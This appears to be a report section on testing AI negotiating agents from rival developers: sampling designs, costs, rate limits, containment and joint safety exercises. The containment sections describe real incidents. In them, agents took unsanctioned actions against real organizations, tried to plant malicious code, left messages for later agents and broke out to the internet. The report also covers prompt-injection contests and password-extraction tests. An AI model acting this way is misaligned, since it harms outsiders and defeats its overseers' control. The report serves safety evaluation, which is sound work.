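| All cross-developer pairings, one role assignment | 9,072 | 2.7 million |
| Reference panel, one role assignment | 980 | 293,000 |
| Covering design, roles included | 504 | 151,000 |

A covering design can miss failures that depend on a combination of three settings. Suppose Claude makes false claims about stock only when it sells to one particular GPT model under the hard prompt. The design pairs those two models in these roles only once, with one of the seller's three prompts, so it has about a one in three chance of including that combination. Covering every combination of three settings would take at least 1,512 pairings. Each selected pairing also needs repeated runs, because an agent may fail only once in 100 runs, whereas ordinary software usually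 fails every time the fault's conditions are met.

### Adaptive sampling

Instead of fixing the whole plan in advance, the tester can let early results decide where the later runs go.

1. Run every pairing a few times, perhaps ten.
2. Estimate each pairing's failure rate and how uncertain that estimate is.
3. Give the next batch of runs to pairings that look bad or remain very uncertain.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then run the worst pairings again from scratch and report only the new figures.

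The last step matters because pairings that look worst after ten runs were partly unlucky, so their early figures overstate the problem.

Adaptive sampling finds common failures in few runs but can miss rare ones. A pairing that fails 20% of the time has only about an 11% chance of passing ten runs in a row. At a failure rate of 1%, that chance is 90%, and later runs then go to other pairings. The tester can reduce this risk by scoring near misses as well as failures. For example, a buyer's agent that often comes within $5 of its client's limit warrants more runs even if it has never exceeded that limit. The tester can also reserve a fixed share of each batch, say a fifth, for pairings drawn at random.

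### Pairings that companies would choose

Companies will drop agents that bargain badly, so some pairings may never become common. A tester can use empirical game-theoretic analysis to try to identify the pairings that would last. The tester treats each agent configuration as a strategy that a client could choose, runs a sample of pairings to estimate what each client gains, and looks for an equilibrium, a state in which no client could do better by switching agents. If a new configuration would beat the current ones, the tester adds it and calculates the equilibrium again. The tester uses most of the remaining runs to test pairings that occur in equilibrium.

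A small example uses invented average gains in dollars per laptop, with failed negotiations counted as zero. The buyer's gain comes first.

| | Neutral seller | Hard seller |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral buyer | 50, 50 | 25, 70 |
| Hard buyer | 70, 25 | 20, 20 |

The same data can imply that two hard bargainers never meet or that they are by far the most common pairing, depending on the equilibrium. A hard buyer facing a neutral seller is an equilibrium, because the buyer would lose $20 by softening and the seller would lose $5 by hardening. The reverse arrangement is also an equilibrium, and two hard bargainers never meet in either. In a third equilibrium, each side picks the hard agent 80% of the time, so two hard bargainers meet in 0.8² = 64% of negotiations.

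The method also assumes that clients choose agents for their bargaining results, but a small firm may use whichever agent comes with its accounting software. It measures only the two clients' gains and leaves out harm to anyone else, so an equilibrium could contain two agents that make money for their clients by cheating a delivery company.

### Weighting by frequency

A more direct approach is to test the pairings that people use. The overall failure rate is the sum of each pairing's failure rate multiplied by its share of real negotiations, so estimates for common pairings should be more precise.

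Suppose one developer supplies half of the agents on each side of the market, another supplies 20%, another 10%, and the other five 4% each. If buyers and sellers choose their agents independently, about 69% of negotiations are between agents from different developers. Of those, 29% are between the two largest developers' agents. The ten pairings among the five smallest developers together account for less than 5%, so dropping them would remove more than a third of the pairings to test while barely affecting the overall estimate.

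An outside tester rarely knows these shares, especially where business platforms let customers choose the model, and they change with each major release. More seriously, dishonest clients don't choose agents at random. If one obscure seller's agent is unusually good at persuading a popular buyer's agent to overpay, fraudsters have a reason to find and use it, and a rare pairing can become common within weeks. Weighting pairings by frequency therefore suits a study of ordinary accidents much better than one of deliberate abuse.

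### A model with one effect per agent

The largest saving comes from statistics. Suppose the average outcome when agent i buys from agent j is

yᵢⱼ = μ + bᵢ + sⱼ

where μ is the overall average, bᵢ is agent i's effect as a buyer and sⱼ is agent j's effect as a seller. The tester then has to estimate fewer than 300 numbers instead of 18,144 separate averages. It can run a small share of the pairings, fit the model and predict the rest. For failure rates, the same sum should apply to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%.

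This model has no term for effects specific to a particular pair, which are what the tester wants to find. If Claude and GPT each negotiate well with every other agent but mislead each other, the model predicts a good result and the tester never runs the pairing.

A rough check suggests that most of the apparent pairing effect in Liang and Xu's results comes from separate buyer and seller effects, although three models are a very small sample. They describe bargaining advantage as "relational, not intrinsic", and as a buyer GPT-5.2 did get only 37.9% of the surplus from its own copy, compared with 54.7% from other models. But GPT-5.2 is a hard seller, and the other models included Qwen3-Max, by far the softest seller of the three, which kept only 27.3% of the surplus. The equation above, fitted only to the averages from mixed pairings and assuming equal numbers of runs in each direction,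 predicts that a GPT-5.2 buyer would get about 41% from a GPT-5.2 seller, which is close to the measured 37.9%. The Hanabi scores also fit a model with one effect per agent, since the mixed teams scored between the two same-model teams.

Affonso's data fit less well. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 68.5% of the time after its partner cooperated but only 5.1% after its partner defected. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in either case (2.1% and 1.0%). Claude's average across all partners, 39.8%, is a poor guide to how it would treat GPT-5 Nano. It would be better to describe each agent by its two reactions. If x and y are the long-run cooperation rates of Claude and GPT-5 Nano when they meet, then roughly

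x = 0.051 + (0.685 − 0.051)y

y = 0.010 + (0.021 − 0.010)x

The solution is x ≈ 5.8% and y ≈ 1.1%. With two numbers per agent, the tester can predict a collapse in cooperation that they would miss with one, without running the pairing. So part of what looks like an effect specific to the pairing arises because the model describes each agent too simply.

The better reply to the objection is to use the model's predictions as a baseline and look for pairings that depart from them. The tester runs a sparse sample of pairings, spread across all developers, models and prompts, and compares each result with its prediction. Suppose the model predicts that a pairing will reach a deal within both clients' limits in 80% of runs, but only 18 of 30 runs (60%) do. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/30), or about 7.3 percentage points, so the result is 2.7 standard errors below the prediction. In a sample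 of 1,000 pairings, about seven would be at least that far off in either direction by chance. The tester should therefore run each suspicious pairing again before drawing conclusions.

Departures from the predictions may also cluster by developer pair. If most Claude-GPT pairings fall slightly below their predictions, no single pairing may stand out, but their average will. The tester can detect this by adding one term for each ordered pair of developers, 56 in total. *MERIT Feedback* suggests also adding a term for shared model families, because related models reached more deals.

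### Failures that still escape

Sparse sampling works when a problem is common within a pairing or shared by many pairings, but it is likely to miss a rare failure confined to one pairing. Suppose one pairing out of 18,144 leads to an unauthorized payment in 1% of runs, and the tester samples a tenth of all pairings with 30 runs each. The sample has a 10% chance of including that pairing, and 30 runs then have a 26% chance of producing the failure at least once, so the tester has a 2.6% chance of seeing it. Even if the failure did occur, one bad run in 30 would hardly stand out from the prediction.

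Finding rare failures through more runs is expensive, so the tester should also try to make them more likely. If an agent once treated its partner's claim of authorization as proof, the tester can put that claim in the opening messages of many other pairings and see which agents accept it. This shows which pairings can produce the failure, but it doesn't give a realistic estimate of how often the failure occurs.

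Some failures need more than two agents. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) studied Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in populations of hundreds that shared a resource or contributed to a common good. The paper warns that a model can rank highly on standard evaluations and still produce strategies that undermine cooperation in a large population. Its agents followed fixed strategies with only two possible actions, a much simpler setting than bargaining over laptops. But if many buyers' agents competed for the same 200 laptops, pairwise tests would reveal little about shortages or price spikes. The tester could add a few of the 330 groups of four and check whether the pairwise results predict theirs.

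A workable plan combines several of these methods. The tester could run the 504 pairings of the covering design 30 times each and fit the model with one effect per agent. The tester would then give 299 runs each to the 50 pairings that look most suspicious and to 50 others drawn at random from all 18,144. This plan takes about 45,000 runs, less than 1% of the full total. The random 50 show how much the screening misses. If none of them contains a serious failure, the tester can be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of all pairings, or about 1,000, have one that 299 runs would reveal.

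## Running the test within rate limits, budgets and safety controls

The negotiations run on the servers of eight developers, each of which limits how fast a customer can send requests and how much the customer can spend. These limits slow the test. The limits and the developers' safety controls can also change the test's results, because they interrupt some kinds of negotiation more often than others.

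### How developers limit use

Developers measure and charge for text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Anthropic's documentation page *Rate limits* lists separate per-minute caps on requests, input tokens (which the model reads) and output tokens (which it writes). Customers on Start, the lowest standard tier, may send Claude Opus 5.5 up to 4,000 requests and 2 million input tokens a minute. On Scale, the highest tier with published limits, they may send up to 13,000 requests and 10 million input tokens a minute. New customers may begin on an Evaluation tier, with lower limits that rise as they build a history.

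Anthropic may enforce a cap of 60 requests a minute as one request a second. A tester that starts 50 negotiations at once could therefore get errors without exceeding the per-minute cap.

Anthropic also caps monthly spending, at $500 on Start, $1,000 on Build and $200,000 on Scale. A customer that reaches its cap loses access until the first day of the next month, unless Anthropic agrees to a higher limit.

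OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes both per-minute and daily caps. OpenAI assigns tiers by how much a customer has paid so far. Paying $5 opens Tier 1, which has a usage limit of $100 a month, and paying $1,000 opens Tier 5, which has a limit of $200,000 a month. Requests can fail even within these limits if traffic grows too quickly. OpenAI advises customers sending more than 1 million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes.

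Extra API keys don't raise a tester's rate limits, because both companies apply their limits to the whole organization. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement also forbids customers to circumvent rate limits, so a tester who needs more capacity has to ask for it or move up a tier. A developer may want proof of identity before giving a customer access to its most capable models. It makes sense to set up all eight accounts well before the first run.

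Some models are unavailable at any price. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in a letter published in September 2026 that no organization outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI has since begun testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though the minister did not name them all.

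### What a negotiation costs

A model keeps no memory of a negotiation between requests, so the harness usually sends the whole history again at every turn. Suppose each message in the laptop negotiation is 300 tokens long and each system prompt is 2,000. The agent that opens reads its system prompt 20 times. It also reads no earlier messages on its first turn, two on its second and 38 on its last, for a total of

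20 × 2,000 + 300 × (0 + 2 + … + 38) = 154,000 tokens

The other agent always has one more message to read, so it reads 160,000 tokens in total. Each agent writes 20 × 300 = 6,000 tokens.

Suppose Claude Opus 5.5 opens the negotiation and Grok 4.7 replies. At list prices, Claude costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, while Grok costs $2 and $6. Claude's side of the negotiation costs $0.736 and Grok's costs $0.356, for a total of about $1.09. The table shows what each plan for choosing pairings would cost at this price, with 299 runs rounded up to 300.

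| Plan | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One pairing | 300 | $328 |
| Covering design, then 100 pairings in depth | 45,000 | $49,000 |
| Reference panel, 980 pairings | 294,000 | $321,000 |
| All 9,072 cross-developer pairings | 2.7 million | $3.0 million |

About 86% of the bill is for tokens the agents read, mostly text they have already read. Cost therefore rises faster than the length of the negotiation. With 80 messages instead of 40, the agents would read about 3.5 times as many tokens.

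The estimate leaves out hidden reasoning, which many models produce before each message and developers generally bill as output. If each message took 1,500 tokens of reasoning, the run would cost another $0.78, or $1.87 in total. Turning reasoning down would save money but change the configuration under test. AISI found that raising the cap on how much compute agents can use changes their measured capability.

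Caching lowers the bill because the developer stores the part of a request that repeats and charges less to read it again. Of the 154,000 tokens that Claude reads, only 13,400 are new (the system prompt and 38 messages). If repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and storing them costs nothing extra, the whole run would cost about $0.32.

Developers usually discount batches, which are large sets of requests that can wait for an answer. But each agent needs the other's last message before it can reply, so the tester would have to request the opening messages of all 300 runs in one batch, the first replies in the next, and so on through 40 batches. If each batch took an hour, the negotiations would take 40 hours.

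The table also applies Claude and Grok prices to all eight developers, and a pairing of two small models would cost much less. Prices can change during the test, too. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI's price changes take effect 14 days after it posts them.

The tester can save runs by stopping when an estimate is precise enough, which AISI's open-source tool optstop does automatically. Estimating the share of runs in which a pairing reaches a deal, to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, takes about 246 runs if the true share is 80% but only about 73 if it is 95%. Early stopping doesn't help with rare failures, because ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 runs without a failure.

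### How long the test takes

If an account allows 400,000 input tokens a minute across all of a developer's models, 300 runs of a pairing would take two hours, because the agent that reads more needs 300 × 160,000 = 48 million tokens. Each developer takes part in 18 × 126 = 2,268 cross-developer pairings, so its share of the full test would take 4,536 hours, or 189 days.

A 189-day test could outlast three models if each stayed current for only about two months, as Claude Opus 5 did before Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Anthropic still listed limits for Opus 5 in November, so the tester could at least finish with the old version. A longer test also gives developers more time to make unannounced updates.

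Anthropic's published limits are higher than the assumed one. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each have their own limit of 2 million input tokens a minute on the Start tier. Running all three in parallel would cut Anthropic's share of the test from 189 days to about 13. Anthropic also doesn't count cached tokens toward most of its input limits, so good caching could make the work roughly ten times faster again.

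The spending caps would stop the test much sooner, as this table shows for Claude's half of each negotiation with Opus 5.5, without caching.

| Tier | Monthly cap | Runs the cap pays for | Time to reach the cap at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 679 | 52 minutes |
| Build | $1,000 | 1,358 | 42 minutes |
| Scale | $200,000 | About 272,000 | 70 hours |

On the Start tier, the tester could complete two pairings a month. Even on Scale, Claude's half of 2,268 pairings would cost about $500,000 at Opus prices and, unless Anthropic raised the spending cap, would have to be spread over three calendar months. For a small research group, the cap is likely to matter more than the rate limit, so the group should agree on a cap with each developer before drawing up a schedule.

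### How limits can change a negotiation

When two developers set different rate limits, one agent can wait much longer than the other. OpenAI raised its GPT-5 limit for Tier 1 customers from 30,000 tokens a minute to 500,000, according to *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini API rate limits are now more than doubled*, a post on its developer forum. A turn late in a negotiation involves reading more than 13,000 tokens, so GPT could take only about two such turns a minute under the old limit. With ten negotiations running at once, each of those turns could take over four minutes, while Claude answered in seconds.

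A language model doesn't notice the delay unless the harness shows it the time, but the delay can still affect the result if the harness has a timeout. Suppose Claude is selling to GPT, and the harness stops waiting for GPT after 60 seconds and passes the turn back to Claude. Claude sees no answer to its offer, takes this as reluctance and cuts its price by $20. In the transcript, GPT appears to have won the discount by holding out, although its request was still in a queue.

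Long negotiations are more likely to hit a limit, because the last request is about six times as large as the first. If the harness discards every run that hits a limit, the remaining data will contain too many quick deals relative to hard-fought negotiations.

When a request hits a rate limit, a good harness stops the clock for both agents, waits and sends the same request again rather than skipping the turn. Each request contains the whole history, so the harness can resume from the last complete message without losing anything. The tester can prevent most interruptions by running only as many simultaneous negotiations as the account with the lowest rate limit can support.

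Retries can cause further problems. OpenAI counts failed requests toward the rate limit, so a harness that keeps retrying prolongs the delay. If a reply breaks off halfway and the harness requests it again, the model may make a different offer, and the other agent should receive only one of them. Anthropic returns the same error number for a rate limit and a spending cap, so a harness that doesn't read the detailed error code might keep retrying until the cap resets on the first of the next month.

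Even identical settings can have unequal effects. Testers usually set a maximum length for each reply. OpenAI counts this maximum toward the rate limit if it is larger than the request, while Anthropic counts only the tokens Claude writes. With a maximum of 20,000 tokens, a 2,000-token opening request would therefore use ten times as much of GPT's quota as its own length requires, while the maximum would have no effect on Claude's quota.

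In a market with many agents, speed can decide who gets the goods. If several buyers' agents compete for the same 200 laptops and each acts as soon as its model replies, the agent with the highest rate limit has an advantage unrelated to how it bargains. The tester can remove this advantage by collecting one move from every agent before carrying out any. Real markets may well reward speed, but a test of speed should use real customers' rate limits, which are unlikely to match a research account's.

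### Runs that go missing

Some negotiations will end early for reasons other than rate limits. The tester should decide before the test starts how to treat negotiations that end for each reason, because a tester who decides afterwards will be tempted to choose whatever gives the cleaner result.

| What ended the run | What the tester should do |
|---|---|
| Rate limit, overloaded server or lost connection | Resume from the last complete message |
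| The agent declined to continue | Count it as an outcome and record the agent's reason |
| A developer's safety filter | Report it separately and don't replace the run |
| Account suspension | Report the date and every planned run that the tester lost |

A refusal can be the right decision. When the seller's agent lies about its stock, the buyer's client is better off if the buyer's agent walks away.

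Safety filters are harder to interpret because they may stop the runs that the tester most needs to see. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes an extreme example. When Anthropic's classifier detects a model trying to escape its test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The control is sensible, but anyone who studied only the completed tasks would conclude that the model never tries to escape.

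Suppose filters stop 12 of 300 negotiations, and nine of the 288 that finish include a payment the client never approved. The failure rate among finished runs is 3.1%. Without the filters, the rate across all 300 would have been between 3% (9/300), if none of the stopped runs had led to an unauthorized payment, and 7% (21/300), if all of them had. The tester should report that range. A second pairing with no stopped runs and a 4% failure rate could be safer or less safe than the first.

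Running extra negotiations until 300 have finished would hide this uncertainty. The tester should instead publish the number of runs started, finished and stopped for each pairing and prompt. If filters stop 2% of runs with the neutral prompt and 15% with the hard-bargaining prompt, readers should have much less confidence in the hard-bargaining results.

One agent's message can set off the other's filter, so a log entry that reads only "buyer stopped" may lead testers to blame the wrong side. Testers should record which service stopped the run and the message it was processing.

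A tester can also be suspended for reasons other than suspected distillation. OpenAI promises in its agreement to make reasonable efforts to warn a customer first, but it can suspend without notice where reasonably necessary. If the tester has been running the pairings in random order, the runs completed before the suspension are still a fair sample of the planned runs, but if it saved the hard-bargaining prompts for last, it may have no data on them.

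### Keeping the agents contained

AISI can avoid some missing runs because, as a trusted partner, it can switch off the developers' cybersecurity filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) shows the danger of doing so while the agents have internet access. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. The person who had to approve the code refused, despite pressure from invented identities.

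AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of the test environment. It noticed the problem only when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and it then stopped every run within about an hour. AISI found no evidence that harm resulted, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

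Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. These counts are not a precise comparison of the two models, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. The runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. This kind of contact would invalidate the sample-size calculations for the laptop test, which assume that runs are independent.

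AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could resume most of its evaluations, having tightened its controls on internet access, introduced monitoring of evaluations as they run, and reassessed the design of the evaluations and their environments. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), AISI has since reported that two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated company network.

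Bargaining over laptops is far less dangerous than a hacking exercise, and most testers will leave the developers' filters on. But an agent that can browse, send email or make payments can affect outsiders in either kind of test. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary. A tester should state limits on what the agent may do in the prompt and enforce them in software, since an agent may ignore the prompt.

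Anthropic now requires outside organizations that test its models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to isolate the systems, provide no internet access by default, check the environment beforehand and watch the models throughout, as Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, testers must also have the model itself look for flaws in the environment, under close supervision, and confirm whether each task is possible.

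The last rule also matters for negotiations. AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, and faulty prompts had led some of its agents to believe that they could not succeed within the rules. In a laptop negotiation, no deal is possible within the rules if the buyer's limit is $800 and the seller's minimum is $850. This scenario is useful for testing whether the agents accept failure, but the tester should include it deliberately and report it separately.

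A test environment may also be less isolated than the tester thinks. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity runs and found three incidents in which Claude reached the open internet and gained unauthorized access to real organizations. Claude had been told in the prompt that there was no internet access, but an outside contractor had misconfigured the environment. In a similar test of an OpenAI model, the name of a fictional target matched a real domain, and the model attacked the real site. Testers can avoid such a match by giving an invented business, such as a laptop shop, an address ending in ".test", which the internet's naming system reserves for testing.

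The tester's logs should therefore record the test environment's configuration as well as the model version, as the SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recommends. If a server turns out to have been connected to the internet, the tester can use the logs to find which negotiations ran on it.

### Internet access when agents share an environment

A complete ban on internet access makes a test safer but less realistic. A real buyer's agent might compare prices on ten websites or write to a rival shop for a better offer. In a closed environment, the tester will never discover that the agent tells strangers its client's budget. Isolation also does not keep an agent from realizing that it is in a test. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes (isolated test environments) had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of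 its human operators was.

Closed models run on their developers' servers, so a test that uses them cannot be completely isolated. Testers usually have the harness call the models' APIs from outside the sandbox and run the agents' tools inside it, where the tools can reach only the services the tester has provided.

The tester has to set internet access for the two agents together, because an agent without access can go through the other. If only the buyer's agent may browse, the seller's agent can still ask it to look something up or persuade it to upload a file. Each developer's safety controls may also cover only its own model. Claude's filter might block a harmful action that the other agent then carries out, and neither company would see the whole sequence. The tester therefore needs its own monitor in the shared environment, covering every action by both agents.

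An agent can also leave a message in a shared folder, a mock email account or a public web page, where agents in the next negotiation could find it, as happened in AISI's test. Each run should start in a fresh copy of the environment, and no agent should be able to write to any location that persists after the run.

Saved copies of real web pages and a simulated email service preserve much of the realism. The buyer's agent can still compare ten shops and write to a rival seller, but the seller is simulated too and the message stays inside the test. The tester can plant a tempting but forbidden option, such as a file containing the other client's spending limit, and see which agents open it. If the test needs live access, as it might for a finished shopping product, the tester can allow a short list of sites, block payments and have a person approve each message to an outsider. Waiting for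 approvals would slow the negotiations, which is practical for 50 runs but not for 45,000.

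## Joint tests so far and proposals for a neutral testbed

Anyone who tests rival developers' agents together has to arrange access, quotas and security with each developer separately. A shared host could make these arrangements once for everyone. Since 2025, developers and governments have run several joint tests that partly meet this need, but nearly all of them measured one developer's agent at a time.

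### The 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. OpenAI (2025) tested the same two Claude models. Both companies published their results on 27 August, less than four weeks after Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API.

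Each company tested the other's models through its public API, so the results don't cover ChatGPT or the Claude app. Each also relaxed some of its models' safety filters to prevent the filters from cutting off the tests, an accommodation that ordinary customers can't count on.

In some of Anthropic's tests, an auditing agent built on Claude exchanged messages with an OpenAI model, playing the user and inventing the surroundings. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns, so most were nearly as long as the 40-message laptop negotiation and some were twice as long. But the auditor was there only to test the OpenAI model. It had no client or budget, it ran on a special "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic scored only the OpenAI model. The same software could have tested the two companies' agents against each other if it had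 used ordinary Claude, given each side a client and scored both.

Anthropic found o3 at least as well behaved as its own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. In a test closer to bargaining, OpenAI hid a password in the system prompt and tried to get the model to reveal it. Both Claude models and o3 scored perfectly on the simpler version. In another example, Opus 4 recognized the attack and reasoned that it should not reveal the password, but revealed it anyway. A seller's agent that hides its minimum price has a similar task, except that the buyer's agent has 20 messages in which to draw the price out subtly.

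Both companies warned against exact comparisons. Anthropic ran most of its tests on OpenAI's models in a harness built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of transcripts. Anthropic also left out o3-pro because its testing software didn't support the API that model needed. OpenAI replayed attacks developed against its own models, which probably made that test easier for Claude. Anthropic had likewise designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults. Developers tend to test for their own models' weaknesses, so someone else should write at least some of the scenarios in a shared test.

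The companies differed on how much work the exercise took. OpenAI called the tests straightforward to run, though it wanted more standard software and saw a role for independent evaluators such as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Bowman and colleagues expect such closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take so much organizing, and think releasing test materials openly can reach more people.

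### A second agreement that stalled

A year later, the two companies came close to a more formal arrangement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the report, adds that the companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding contract earlier in 2026. Each company would have received API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and both would have promised not to keep the other's data.

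Accounts of what happened next conflict. On 22 September, Rai (2026) described the talks as still in progress in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. Two days later, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan's article is investment commentary that relies on a podcast's summary, so it is weak evidence that the talks are over. Neither account reports a signed agreement.

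The promise not to keep data would work for solo tests, where the tester can record a score and delete the answers. In a negotiation between Claude and GPT, half of every transcript is the other company's data. Deleting that half would make it impossible to check a disputed result or replay an old conversation to find out which agent had changed. If a third party held the transcripts, each company could keep its promise and the transcripts would still be available for these checks.

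### Exercises by safety institutes

Governments have also jointly tested agents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects safety institutes and similar public bodies. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a project with participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the work on cybersecurity.

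The fraud and leakage part tested two unnamed models, a large closed one and a smaller open-weight one. The institutes ran 158 tasks, drawn from existing datasets and a new Kenyan one, in English and eight other languages. In some tasks, material that the agent would read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to a third party. A dishonest seller's agent might hide a similar instruction in a price list. But the planted text was fixed, so it didn't change when the tested agent hesitated.

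The institutes also hand-wrote some tools that a language model had previously simulated, so that every language version received consistent answers. That made sense for comparing languages, but it removed the unpredictability that a live counterpart would add. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the exercise was meant mainly to improve testing methods, not to rank models. Leaving the models unnamed may have made it easier for so many governments to agree, although buyers of agents would want to know which models failed.

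Two members of the network, the Singapore and Korea institutes, ran a further joint test in June 2026. In Baek, Noh and colleagues' *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, they gave three agents 12 routine jobs, such as processing a refund or preparing for a new employee's first day, while another language model played the user. None of the agents handled every scenario both correctly and safely, and some finished the job but sent information to the wrong people.

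The study had two models in conversation, but the institutes scored only the agent. The simulated user sometimes took on the agent's role by mistake. This would be more serious in a negotiation, because a buyer's agent that started writing as the seller might accept its own offer. A host should check for such role reversals before it counts a deal.

The institutes built two separate environments for the same scenarios, which is the study's most useful idea for a neutral testbed. In Korea's environment, the agent contacts the user by calling a tool, while in Singapore's, the software alternates between the agent and the user. This difference could affect a negotiation, but if GPT gets better prices than Claude in both environments, the environment is less likely to explain the gap.

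Baek and colleagues also scored an agent on a safety criterion only if it reached the step where it could fail, and they separately recorded how often it did not reach that step. For example, an agent that never agrees on a price cannot pay an unauthorized deposit. Without a record of the unreached steps, an agent that abandons most negotiations could look like the safest.

### Contests where people attack the agents

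Rival developers have been more willing to appear side by side in contests run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. One ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and included 22 models (Gray Swan, 2025). Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get the models to break their rules, and about 62,000 succeeded. AISI was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the co-sponsors.

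A later contest focused on prompt injection through emails, websites and similar material. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attacks against 13 models, and that at least one attack succeeded against each model. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the models came from nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and China's DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Each participant saw the models under different random names, which made it harder to single out any one company.

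In the contest, people wrote the attacks and the agents never dealt with each other, but the data could still help to design an interaction test. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones, but not the other way around. A host could therefore look for manipulative messages that work on the most resistant buyer agent, then have a scripted seller send them to the others. CAISI is due to receive the contest's attack strategies, which would give a public body plenty of material for such a test.

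The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the prompt-injection contest from late 2025 to August 2026. It also describes a three-week contest with large prizes that targets production agent harnesses, which are closer to what customers use than a bare model. The developer Reflection and other AI companies sponsor that contest. So competitors will pay for a common test and let an outside company run it, at least when the attackers are people rather than a competitor's model.

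### Software that could host the agents

Suitable software already exists, and some of it is free. Petri is an open-source tool that Anthropic released and Meridian Labs now maintains. It uses one model as an auditor to question a second model, the target, and a third model to score the conversation. Petri was built for one target at a time, but an extension by outside researchers lets the auditor question several. The auditor can choose which target to address and pass messages between targets, and the tester decides which models may communicate with each other.

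The extension's example has three agents of equal rank, built on unspecified models, that must agree on a sensitive decision. A tester could use a model from each of three developers. One drawback for a neutral host is that the auditor, a language model, relays the messages. If Claude were the auditor, Anthropic's model would handle messages between OpenAI's and Google's models and could change an offer by mistake. For the laptop negotiation, ordinary software that passes on each message word for word would be safer.

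Google DeepMind's Concordia simulates social situations and uses a language model to narrate the results of the agents' actions. Every team in its contest had to use Gemma 2, so the contest did not mix models from different developers. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace simulates a market in which customers' agents search for businesses and buy from the businesses' agents. Microsoft has compared models from several developers in it, and a tester could use one company's model for the customers' agents and another's for the businesses' agents.

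Kaggle Game Arena pits rival developers' models against each other. It opened in August 2025 with a chess tournament in which OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final. Google owns Kaggle, and its models also competed. Chess doesn't test whether agents make false stock claims or unauthorized deposits, but Kaggle later added Werewolf, a game of bluffing in conversation, which is closer to bargaining. A host that also competes may be acceptable for games with fixed rules, but it would be harder to accept if Google had to decide whether a rival's agent had lied.

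### Proposals and a funded arena

Reid and colleagues make the most direct proposal for shared testing, a sandbox where organizations evaluate their agents together under conditions close to real use and share the results with each other. Every organization that joins a common agreement would have to take part in joint tests. Until such a testbed exists, they suggest that a company build plausible counterparties itself, though they consider this approach less valid.

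Their proposal is for organizations that deploy agents, such as a retailer and its suppliers, so it would cover the prompts, tools and approval rules that tests of bare models leave out. But a retailer can't promise that OpenAI will keep a model snapshot available or relax a filter, so developers would have to take part too. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on how AI systems cooperate, has also called for new ways to evaluate the risks of interacting agents, but it hasn't set up a testbed for rival developers' products.

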